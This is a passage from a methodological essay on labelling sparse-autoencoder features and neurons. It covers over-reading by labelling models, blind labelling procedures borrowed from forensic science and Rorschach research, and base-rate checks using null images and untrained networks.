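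Linear Explanations came first, but it may have had an advantage because it used SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also helped to select the test images and interpret the workers' answers. With the base rate set back to a flat 1%, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but by a smaller margin, and SigLIP had still selected the images. The language models in the study, including GPT-4o, are also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

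### A bird on a branch

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found that vision-language models make the mistake that Nguyen and colleagues had warned human readers about. For one SAE unit, a model that was shown the top photographs generated the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although the unit seems to respond to the branches.

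They found this with a method that uses no photographs. They gave the vision-language model a blank white image, added the unit's direction to the activations inside its image network, and asked it to describe the image. For the same unit, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries.

Ferrando and colleagues then took two models and examined the 300 units in each whose scores differed most between the two methods. When they gave the labelling model the top photographs with heatmaps, it named an animal for 42% of these units in one model and 48% in the other, although the blank-image method had described a background. When they covered the inactive parts of the photographs instead, the figures fell to 6% and 8%. Heatmaps leave the animal visible, and the labelling model apparently fails to disregard it.

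These units are the most extreme cases, so the percentages don't apply to units in general. The blank-image labels aren't known to be correct either, and a model did the sorting into animals and backgrounds. On most measures the blank-image method actually did worse. One measure was the chance that an image generated from the label would activate the unit more than a random photograph. For one model this was 0.68 with the blank image, 0.79 with top photographs and heatmaps, and 0.84 when the researchers combined the two methods. (This kind of measure fails the missing-labels test, so it may favour narrow labels.)

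Other recent methods try to give the labelling model better evidence. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes labels, an image generator draws them, and the unit's responses guide the next proposals. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models write better labels when their prompts include contrasting examples. The networks being labelled include ones that classify skin lesions. Adding contrasting examples is sensible, given how much the weakly activating photographs helped the model in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

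### Faces in blank patches

A model can also produce a label for something that isn't in the picture. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used photographs of objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets. Six vision models were used to classify each face as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The main test used 400 faces that people had judged to be something other than human.

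If a model answers "human" because of the arrangement of eyes and mouth, it should give that answer less often when the arrangement is gone. Chen and colleagues made three controls from each photograph: a piece of the background, the face cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the face's average colour. The table shows how often each model answered "human".

| Model | Face-like object | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
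|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM answered "human" mainly when the arrangement was there. The other four gave that answer at least as often for backgrounds and shuffled faces. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but Qwen2-VL also called every plain patch human. When Chen and colleagues asked it for open-ended descriptions of 20 of these patches, it described a person every time, and it did the same when they gave it no image.

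The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The table comes from a version of the question that defined the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face". When the researchers gave only the category names, Qwen2-VL called none of the plain patches human. When they mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 called all of the plain patches human.

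CLIP's errors have a simpler cause. It picks the category description that best matches the picture, and almost no picture matches "none of the above". Chen and colleagues rewrote the descriptions so that "other" referred to concrete things such as textures. The smaller CLIP model then put 62% of shuffled faces in "other", up from 0.5%.

All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody asked them to label units. Still, the experiment shows why a labelling model's answer needs a control. A researcher who gets the label "human face" from Qwen2-VL would also need to know how the model labels a plain patch.

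### Three models take the Rorschach test

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds* (2026), Csigó and Cserey showed the ten Rorschach cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. GPT-4o answered the usual question, but the other two gave usable answers only after the researchers told them to respond as a human test-taker. People or human activity appeared in 7 of GPT-4o's 15 answers, 5 of Grok 3's 10 and 4 of Gemini's 20. Grok 3 also wrote that one card reminded it of folding painted paper at school.

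This is weaker evidence about over-reading than the experiment with faces, because no answer to an inkblot can be wrong in the way that "human" is wrong for a plain patch. The study tested each model only once, and the models' training data probably included discussions of these famous cards. GPT-4o's output included a claim to know the test. Still, the study shows how readily such models produce a detailed story from a picture that contains very little information.

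Csigó and Cserey also asked a fourth model, from Anthropic, to summarise the transcripts. Its summaries sounded plausible, but it counted the answers correctly for only one of the three models and made mistakes when tallying what had suggested them. The researchers decided on their own coding by consensus and didn't measure how well they would have agreed if they had coded separately.

### Machines and people as readers

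The clearest advantage of machines is that they can label far more units than people can. They also allow fairer comparisons, because every unit can get the same instructions and the same number of examples. And they are easy to blind. A human reader can't forget a colleague's theory about a layer, but a model starts each new request with only its training and what the researcher puts in the prompt.

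The labelling model's training is harder to control. Models that learned from the same web pages are likely to share associations, as the Chapmans' clinicians seem to have done, so asking a second model to confirm a label may add little. Scores such as simulation are safer because they compare predictions with the unit's real activations, which shared associations can't change. But these scores can't distinguish the label "dog" from the label "fur" if nearly every furry thing in the test photographs is a dog.

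The scores also need baselines, because people did better than chance at matching photographs even when the network was untrained. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in automated scores.

Weak labels are harder to notice when they are fluently written. A model that must write one specific sentence without hedging has to produce a label even when there is no pattern, whereas readers in the BERT study could report that they saw none.

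## How to label feature images blind

A person who labels a unit usually knows more about it than the images show, such as which layer it comes from, what a colleague called the unit next to it, and what result would help the project. Blind labelling means writing a label without this information, and without knowing which images are null images.

Researchers have rarely labelled feature images blind. Much of the procedure comes from psychologists, forensic scientists and physicists, who have all worked blind.

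### Blind readings in three other fields

In 1959 the psychologists Kenneth Little and Edwin Shneidman asked experts in four tests, including the Rorschach, to describe people they had never met, using only the test records. Other clinicians described the same people from their life histories. The two sets of descriptions agreed only modestly. Because the experts couldn't pick up answers by talking to the people, blinding showed how much they could learn from the test itself, though it didn't improve their readings.

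People can agree on interpretations even when they work blind. In *The Interclinician Reliability of Rorschach Interpretation in Four Data Sets* (2005), Meyer, Mihura and Smith had clinicians interpret the inkblot scores of 55 psychiatric patients. Each record was identified by a code number, and the practising clinicians' only clue about the group was the word "patients" in their instructions and consent form. The clinicians agreed substantially, but they all interpreted the same scores using the same system, so they may have agreed because they had learned the same rules.

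Forensic scientists have the best evidence that outside information changes what people see. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which examiners' expectations influenced their conclusions. In an experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. Some read that one of the three had committed similar crimes. Others saw scores that supposedly showed how similar facial recognition software had rated each face to the criminal's. The researchers had assigned this information at random, yet people thought a face looked more like the criminal's when it was paired with a history of similar crimes or a high score.

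All the possible matches were innocent, but 57% of people in the first task and 74% in the second picked one. Some people would presumably have picked a face anyway, so the measure of bias is the change in perceived similarity, not these percentages. That change is a good reason to hide earlier labels and automated scores from anyone who reads a feature image.

Hiding the information works better than trying hard to be fair. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that people can't remove a bias by willpower, and that experience can make it worse by strengthening their expectations. King and Koehler's results fit this account, since their students still saw false links in handwriting after being warned.

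Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants often fell too close to the published values, given how imprecise the measurements were (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015, *Blind analysis*). This was probably because physicists searched for mistakes when a value surprised them but stopped looking when they got the value they expected. Some physicists now have a computer alter the data so that they don't know their result until they have "mostly completed their data analysis" (Stanford News, 2015). A reader of feature images can also stop too early, by looking through photographs only until a snout appears and then writing "dog snouts".

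### Preparing and labelling the images

Blind labelling needs at least two parties, a preparer who knows where the images come from and a reader who doesn't. The preparer can be a computer program.

1. The preparer picks units by a rule fixed in advance, such as a random sample from each layer, and adds some null images.
2. For each unit, the preparer collects photographs from the whole range of activation and splits them at random into two halves. Near-duplicates go into the same half.
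3. The preparer gives each set a random code, removes file names, and shuffles the sets separately for each reader.
4. The reader looks at one half and writes a label or "no clear reading", with a confidence from 1 to 5.
5. The reader names one type of image that should activate the unit and one similar type that should not.
6. The preparer saves these answers so that nobody can change them unnoticed, then tests them on the other half and on new images of the two types.
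7. New readers try to match the labels to the image sets.
8. The preparer reveals which sets came from which units and which were null.

Language model researchers have used parts of this procedure, with passages of text instead of photographs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), 12 raters judged 342 units from two kinds of SAE, in random order and without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. They wrote an explanation if they had one and marked each unit interpretable, uninterpretable or "maybe". Because of a debugging problem, the raters saw one group of units separately, so they knew which part of the network it came from. The paper reports this, so readers can discount the affected ratings.

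The raters for *Jumping Ahead* (2024) also worked blind, and they saw passages from each unit's full activation range. They found three kinds of SAE about equally interpretable. The paper introduced one of the three, so anyone who knew which units came from it would have had a reason to rate them generously.

By contrast, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors worked together to inspect 30 random units from each SAE. They warned that they might have been overconfident about some units and missed the pattern in others. Two people who discuss each unit as they go also produce only one reading, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

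Models need blinding too, because a prompt can contain a hint. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two AI judges rate the coherence of 75 units from three SAEs. The study labeled the units F01 to F75 to hide which SAE each came from and how often it was active. It also balanced the three groups for how often their units were active, so that a difference in rarity wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in quality. The ratings did not differ significantly between one of the new SAEs and an ordinary one, but with only 25 units from each, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

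People, like labelling models, need to be free to answer "no clear reading", above all for null images.

Hiding the file name may not be enough, since the pictures can reveal where they came from. Synthesised images from early layers tend to show simple lines and textures, and the size of the squares in a heatmap can identify the network. MacCoun and Perlmutter recognise a similar difficulty in other sciences, where researchers have to hide the result while keeping what they need for a proper analysis. A simple check is to ask readers afterwards to guess the layer, the hypothesis and which sets were null. If they guess the hypothesis much better than chance, the labels weren't really blind.

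### Predicting the other half

Suppose a reader sees nine photographs of dogs, five of them wearing red collars, and labels the feature "red collars". If the collars were a coincidence, few dogs in the other half of the images will wear one, and the label will fail. Testing a label on the same images used to write it can't catch this mistake.

To run the test, the preparer can pair photographs from the unseen half, matching one that activates the unit strongly with a similar one that activates it weakly. A new reader, given only the written label and the pairs, picks the photograph in each pair that better fits the label. The reader needs to be new because the first may remember details of the pictures that the label leaves out. A reader who guesses will get half the pairs right on average, and 15 or more out of 20 about 2% of the time.

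The photographs that activate the unit weakly should resemble those that activate it strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) raises the concern that a test mixing the strongest examples with random ones is fairly easy, because the random ones usually activate the unit very little.

Even a well-made test of this kind can't separate things that nearly always appear together in the image collection, such as dogs and grass. The two predictions in step 5 help because the preparer can look for images outside the collection.

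Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, score labels for language-model units with a similar pair of predictions. An AI model reads the label and writes some inputs that should activate the unit and some closely related ones that should not. Act is the share of the first group that activates the unit, and Bnd is the share of the second group that leaves it inactive. The score is

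S = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Suppose a unit responds to fur and a reader labels it "dog". The reader predicts that dogs will activate it and that cats won't. The preparer tries ten photographs of each. Eight of the dogs activate the unit, but so do nine of the cats, so Act is 0.8 and Bnd is 0.1:

S = 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18

An ordinary average would be 0.45, which would make the label look half right. Liu and colleagues pass a label only if Act and Bnd both reach 0.8.

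Their system can revise a label up to ten times in response to such scores. This is a sensible way to find a label, but after several attempts one may pass partly by luck, so the final version needs a test on inputs not used in the revisions.

The test is too easy if the reader predicts only that the unit will respond to dogs and not to empty beaches. One remedy is to have a second blind reader propose a rival label for the same photographs. The preparer can then look for images on which the two labels disagree, such as a hairless dog if the labels are "dog" and "fur".

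### Matching ten labels to ten image sets

A label can predict its own unit's behaviour fairly well and still be too vague to distinguish that unit from others. The label "texture" would have this fault, as Forer's personality sketch did. To test for this, new readers receive ten labels and ten image sets from the unseen halves, in random order, and match each label to one set.

A reader who pairs them at random has a 1 in 10 chance of getting any particular label right, so the expected number of correct matches is 10 × 1/10 = 1. To find the chance of exactly k correct matches among n labels, count the ways to choose which k are right, multiply by the ways to get all the others wrong, and divide by the number of possible pairings:

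P(k) = C(n, k) × D(n − k) / n!

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels from n, and D(m) is the number of ways to arrange m labels so that none is in its right place. The chance of exactly four correct matches out of ten is C(10, 4) × D(6) / 10! = 210 × 265 / 3,628,800, or about 1.5%. Adding the chances of five or more brings the total to 1.9%.

That calculation assumes that the reader learns nothing from the labels. Suppose instead that five of the units respond to animals and five to buildings, and that the reader can tell from a label only which group its unit belongs to. The reader then matches at random within each group.

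| Correct matches | Labels tell the reader nothing | Labels reveal only "animal" or "building" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.2% |

Four correct matches are therefore good evidence that the labels contain some information, but weaker evidence that they are more specific than "animal" or "building". To test whether "dog snouts" is more informative than "animal", the preparer should choose ten sets that all contain animals.

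Psychologists ran into this problem in three studies, published between 1942 and 1955, in which clinicians matched written reports to Rorschach records. Meyer and colleagues point out that one obvious clue can decide a match. If only one report mentions a preoccupation with sex and only one record contains several sexual answers, clinicians will pair them correctly even if they disagree about everything else in the report. Similarly, people can match a label such as "dog snouts, usually on grass, often brown" to the right images because of the grass alone.

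Adding image sets helps more than adding readers, because readers who share associations may make the same lucky guesses about the ten sets.

A matching test also can't detect that the label "dog" is wrong for the fur unit if the unit's photographs mostly show dogs. The test with dogs and cats is better for that.

### Staged disclosure

Some information is both useful and likely to bias the reader. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but one who sees it first may find matching details in a smudged mark from the crime scene. In 2008 a group of scientists and lawyers proposed *Sequential Unmasking* for interpreting DNA, in which the examiner studies and documents the crime scene evidence before seeing anything about the suspect.

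The original method let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they recorded the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) thought this too lenient, because recording a biased change doesn't prevent it. They suggested limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add details but not remove them. They also wanted examiners to state their confidence at the start, so that they could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, while changing a confident one might require a blind review by someone else.

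A later version of the method also specifies the order in which to disclose information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a unit in an image network, a reasonable order would be photographs, heatmaps, the synthesised image and then circuit context (the unit's connections to other units and those units' existing labels). Photographs come first because they are direct examples of what activates the unit. Heatmaps add information but direct the reader's attention, sometimes to the wrong place, as the "Despair" unit shows. The synthesised image comes third because it depends partly on the regulariser, and circuit context comes last because it usually includes other people's labels.

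A reader's record for one unit might look like this (the example is invented):

| Stage | New evidence | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | photographs | dog | 3 |
| 2 | heatmaps, brightest on the animals' backs | fur | 4 |
| 3 | synthesised image of a hairy texture | fur | 5 |
| 4 | strong connections to a unit labelled "dog head" | dog fur | 4 |

The change at stage 2 has a clear reason and replaces a tentative label. At stage 4, the reader narrows a label they were sure of because of another label that may be wrong. Whether to keep that change should depend on a second blind reading or a test on photographs of cats.

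The weights are a different kind of context, and for the curve detectors they were some of the strongest evidence available. A preparer can show the pattern of weights at stage 4 and hold back the names of the connected units until a fifth stage.

It is unclear whether limits on revision improve accuracy. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which a mistaken identification followed substantial changes to the first analysis, but a single mistake is weak evidence. That research does show that revisions can be recorded. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* reports that examiners could change their markings after seeing the comparison print, and that the researchers recorded every change.

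### Which steps researchers have tried on feature images

| Step | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Hiding how strongly each image activates the unit | Cammarata sorted more than 800 images this way for a curve detector, but knew the hypothesis |
| Hiding the layer and the type of SAE | blind ratings of language-model units |
| Mixing in sets with no pattern to find | random sentences in the BERT study |
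| Predicting the response to new photographs | several experiments on image networks |
| Predicting which similar inputs won't activate the unit | Liu and colleagues, on language-model units |
| Matching | people matched photographs to photographs in the study by Passi and colleagues, without labels |
| Staged disclosure | forensic work only |

Held-out prediction therefore has the most direct support, while staged disclosure is supported only by analogy. None of these studies had people label the same units both blind and in the ordinary way, so they can't show how much blinding improves labels for feature images.

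An experiment like the one with faces could measure this. Researchers could tell a random half of the readers that a layer mostly detects vehicles, tell the other half that it mostly detects animals, and have both groups label the same units. If their labels were similar, blinding would matter less than the forensic evidence suggests.

### Context, exploration and time

Forensic examiners have long objected that context makes them more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the decision mathematically. Irrelevant information, such as photographs of a murder victim, can make an examiner require less similarity before declaring a match. In Thompson's model, this can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

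The objection is stronger for neural networks, where some context is relevant. In the earlier example of a layer with 20 dog detectors and 100 fur detectors, a reader who knew those numbers would be right to prefer "fur" for a grid full of dogs. But a researcher can apply the base rate after the reader has finished, which avoids counting it twice. Applying it once makes "dog" 40% likely, as before. If the reader has already allowed for it and a colleague applies it again, the probability falls to about 12%.

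Earlier labels can cause a similar error on a larger scale. Dror uses the term "bias snowball" for the way biases build up in a legal case when its parts are not independent. If a reader mistakenly labels one unit "dog" and the next reader uses that label to interpret a connected unit, the two labels will support each other without any new evidence.

Researchers should keep exploratory readings separate from confirmatory ones, so that strict rules don't prevent discoveries. Nobody predicted high-low frequency detectors, and a researcher who could only test hypotheses chosen in advance might never have found them. In an exploratory reading, a researcher can look at anything, talk to colleagues and change the label as often as they like, and the resulting label is a hypothesis. A confirmatory reading tests that hypothesis on images that nobody used to form it, with a new reader who doesn't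 know what it is. A paper should state which kind of reading produced each label.

Blinding also leaves more freedom than preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding to psychologists as an alternative. An analyst who can't see the outcome can still adapt the plan to odd features of the data, and a blind reader can ask for more photographs from the middle of a unit's range without knowing which label that will favour. MacCoun and Perlmutter expect blinding to help with discovery too, because it exposes researchers to patterns they weren't looking for.

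Blind labeling takes extra time, though a program can do most of the preparation. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers forensic laboratories a worksheet for deciding what an examiner should see and when. A similar worksheet would work for feature images.

Researchers also don't need to label every unit blind. Arble, Steinert and colleagues (2024), in *Ideational Slippage in Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, had a random quarter of their Rorschach records reviewed blind and found excellent agreement. But their final sample had only 16 people, so a quarter of it would be four records. The number of units checked matters more than the percentage. If blind readers confirm 80 labels out of a random 100, they would probably confirm between about 72% and 88% of the whole collection, whether it contains ten thousand units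 or a million.

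## Base-rate checks: how often meaningless features get a convincing label

Suppose blind readers confidently label 80 out of 100 units. The value of that result depends on how often the same readers would label a null image. If they label 10 null images out of 100, most of the 80 labels probably describe something real about the units. If they label 75, the 80 labels are mainly evidence that these readers find patterns easily. The labelling rate for null images serves the same purpose as norms in inkblot testing, because it supplies the false alarm rate for Bayes' rule.

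### Dogs in a random grid

The simplest null image is a grid of photographs picked at random. Suppose that 12% of the photographs in a collection show dogs. The chance that a random grid of nine contains at least one dog is

1 − 0.88⁹ ≈ 0.68

Three dogs in a grid might persuade readers, though one would not persuade many. A researcher who made 1,000 random grids would find about 83 (8%) with at least three dogs.

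The reader also doesn't have to be looking for dogs. Suppose there are 20 unrelated things that a reader might notice in a photograph, such as water or something red, and that each appears in 12% of photographs. The chance that at least one of them appears three or more times in a random grid is

1 − (1 − 0.083)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A reader who accepts any theme shared by a third of the photographs could therefore label about four in five random grids. Real readers are stricter, though at least one of the two readers in the BERT study found a pattern in about half of the random sets.

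The photographs that most activate a real unit usually share a much stronger theme than photographs in a random grid, so doing better than random grids is a low standard. Doing better than an untrained network is harder.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by giving networks random weights. Some of the maps still looked plausible, so a plausible map was poor evidence about what a network had learned.

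Labels for SAE units have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models of 70 million to 7 billion weights with three random versions of each. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input.

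They trained SAEs on every version and had another language model label 100 random units from each SAE. They scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test that uses marked words. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably worse for the smallest.

Some labels do score low on this test. As a control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Labels for units in this control scored close to chance.

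In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each unit is active, and its decoder determines the direction each unit contributes when the SAE rebuilds the original activations. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. They then had GPT-4o-mini label 200 units from each version and predict, from each label, which of 100 passages activated the unit. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from the fully trained SAE's labels scored 0.90, and those from one of the partly random versions scored 0.87.

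This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the 0.87 comes from a version in which only the decoder was restricted. A label describes when a unit is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained without restriction. The decoder was not entirely random either. Training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

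The version with a frozen encoder is a better null for labels, because its units' responses depend on random directions. About 30% of those units scored above 0.7, a much lower share than in a trained SAE. A labelling model can therefore write fairly accurate labels even for some units that were never trained to respond to anything in particular.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they describe their random versions as matching the trained SAEs on the other measures. The trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on rebuilding the activations, in 21 of 30 on finding known concepts, and in 20 of 30 on making targeted changes to the model's answers. The gaps were often small, though, and a researcher who had only the random version's scores might have been satisfied with them.

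In a second experiment, the researchers generated the activations themselves, so they knew the true features. They created 3,200 features, some far more common than others, and mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

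When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. TopK may not keep this advantage in real networks, because its partly random versions came close to the trained one there too. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Nobody labelled the units, so the experiment can't show whether the failed units would have received convincing labels. It suggests that an SAE can look successful while most of its units match no single true feature.

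Korznikov and colleagues also compared feature images from trained and random SAEs for CLIP, using photographs from several points in each unit's activation range. Some trained units in two of the four layers had clearer themes than the random ones, but many trained units in the other two layers were ambiguous. They gave no counts. They could have measured a false alarm rate with the same pictures by having readers label both groups without knowing which was which.

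### What an untrained network passes on

A network with random weights still receives real text or real photographs, and it can pass on some of their structure. Suppose that an input x is a mixture of a few things from a long list of possibilities:

x = Dz + noise

Here z records which things are present, with most entries zero, and D gives the pattern of numbers that each thing contributes. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

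Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The patterns have changed from D to WD, but the same few things are present, so an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility. In small simulations, they also found that random networks can make their input look more like a mixture of a few things.

On this account, many labels for random networks are correct. A unit in a random language model might respond to the word "serendipitous" because that word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. A reader who labels the unit "serendipitous" would be over-reading only if they concluded that training produced the feature. In an image network, a unit with random weights might similarly respond to blue skies, which would help explain why people do better than chance at matching photographs for an untrained network.

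Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this account when they measured how widely each unit's activity was spread across different words. Units in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those units respond to more abstract things. The label scores did not reflect this difference. Earlier research on chess-playing networks had found that SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not already appear in the input as separate items.

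*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports two experiments that show how much of the information in a network's activations can come from its input. In the first, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than chance at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In the second, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the outputs of random layers applied to those embeddings still explained 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, but the embeddings already contained much of the location information.

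Other measures separate trained from untrained networks more clearly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a language model before and after its training and compared them using concepts that people had already labelled. One measure, sparse probing, tests whether a few units can predict something such as a person's profession from a biography. Another starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender and tests whether switching off a few units removes the confusion. The SAEs for the trained model did significantly better on both measures, but their label scores were only slightly higher.

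Classifiers that used the original activations were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one, so part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the network rather than the SAE. The untrained model scored better on a third measure, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result because the measure depends on how accurate the classifiers were to begin with.

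*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in image networks. It compares SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 with SAEs that had random weights. Several existing measures could not reliably distinguish the two, but the paper's own two measures could. The first tests whether a small group of units is active on the photographs people have marked as showing, for example, a striped belly. The second uses pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and tests whether those units respond to the change.

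Klotz and colleagues also subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This matters because a larger SAE has more units that could match a concept by luck.

These measures are better evidence of learning than an average label score, but they only cover concepts that somebody has marked in advance. Researchers who find unexpected features, such as high-low frequency detectors, still need null images.

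### The dead salmon and four kinds of mistake

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 places, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond. Someone who looks through thousands of a network's units for a few convincing pictures runs the same risk of finding them by chance.

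Statistical corrections solve the salmon's problem by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks can also fail in ways these corrections don't address. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the table adds examples from feature images.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | the result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | another sample of photographs leads to another label |
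| Misspecification | no explanation of the permitted kind fits well | the reader must describe a unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts in one short phrase |
| Non-identifiability | incompatible explanations fit equally well | "dog" and "fur" both fit all nine photographs |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | readers can name a unit's grid, so the researcher concludes that training produced the feature |

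Null images help most with the last of these. They don't help a reader choose between "dog" and "fur", because the grid for a fur unit will look more coherent than a random grid under either label. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, and more data of the same kind won't solve it.

In a small example from the paper, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Someone who only watches the system, or who switches off one component to see whether the output changes, can explain the output by A alone or by B alone. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A matters, and doing the same to B shows that B matters too. Similarly, photographs of a hairless dog and a fur coat can be used to test the labels "dog" and "fur" separately.

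### Choosing a null image

Different null images answer different questions, so a researcher has to choose one that suits the claim.

| Null image | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of random photographs | how often the collection supplies a theme by itself | almost any unit will produce a more coherent grid |
| Top photographs for a unit in an untrained network | whether training made units easier to name | the unit may respond to something real but simple, such as blue sky |
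| Top photographs for a random direction in the trained network | whether the unit is easier to name than an arbitrary mixture of its neighbours | the mixture still contains learned features |
| Photographs from the middle of the unit's own ranking | whether readers need the strongly activating photographs at all | some trace of the feature may remain |
| Synthesis with no unit as the target | what the regulariser or generator draws without the unit | some regularisers draw nothing |

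An untrained network is the right baseline for testing whether a network has learned to detect dogs, while random directions are the right baseline for testing whether a particular neuron is a natural thing to study. In the BERT study, random directions did as well as neurons. That is evidence against treating individual neurons as natural things to study, but not against claims about what the network learned, because BERT had certainly learned something. Middle-ranked photographs are useful mainly in forced-choice tasks, where Colin and colleagues used them to test how well people could do by elimination.

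To synthesise a picture with no target, the researcher drops the activation a(x) from the usual goal and keeps only the regulariser:

x* = argmax (−R(x))

If R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, the result is a plain patch of colour, which no reader would mistake for a feature image. But a generator network will still produce an image of an object. If it often produces birds, a bird in some unit's picture is weak evidence about that unit. For simpler regularisers, the researcher can instead use a unit in an untrained network as the target.

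A null image should look as much like a real one as possible apart from the learned feature. If readers can spot null images because they are blurry or grey, they will leave those images unlabelled, and the real units will look better than they are. The choice of random weights can also affect the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that random models resembled the trained model more closely when their weights matched the trained ones in average and spread than when they had the model's original starting weights. Researchers should say which null they used, and preferably try more than one.

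Base-rate checks also need enough null images. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes a study of whether interpretability methods could reveal odd behaviours that researchers had deliberately given to language models. The team checked what SAE labels suggested on prompts unrelated to those behaviours. The noise there was so high that it left little usable signal, and the team excluded SAEs from its main results. However, it estimated the noise from only seven control scores, and some of its estimates were higher than all seven.

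### From labelling rates to meaningful units

With a labelling rate for null images, a researcher can estimate how many units are meaningful. Suppose that readers label 80% of real feature images and 55% of null images. Suppose also that they label 95% of images from units known to be meaningful, such as the curve detectors. If m is the share of real units that are meaningful, then

0.80 = 0.95m + 0.55(1 − m)

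m = (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.625

So about 62% of the units are meaningful. For 1,000 units, the numbers are as follows.

| | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 594 | 206 | 800 |
| Not labelled | 31 | 169 | 200 |
| Total | 625 | 375 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 labels, 594 (74%) belong to meaningful units and the other 206 (26%) to meaningless ones.

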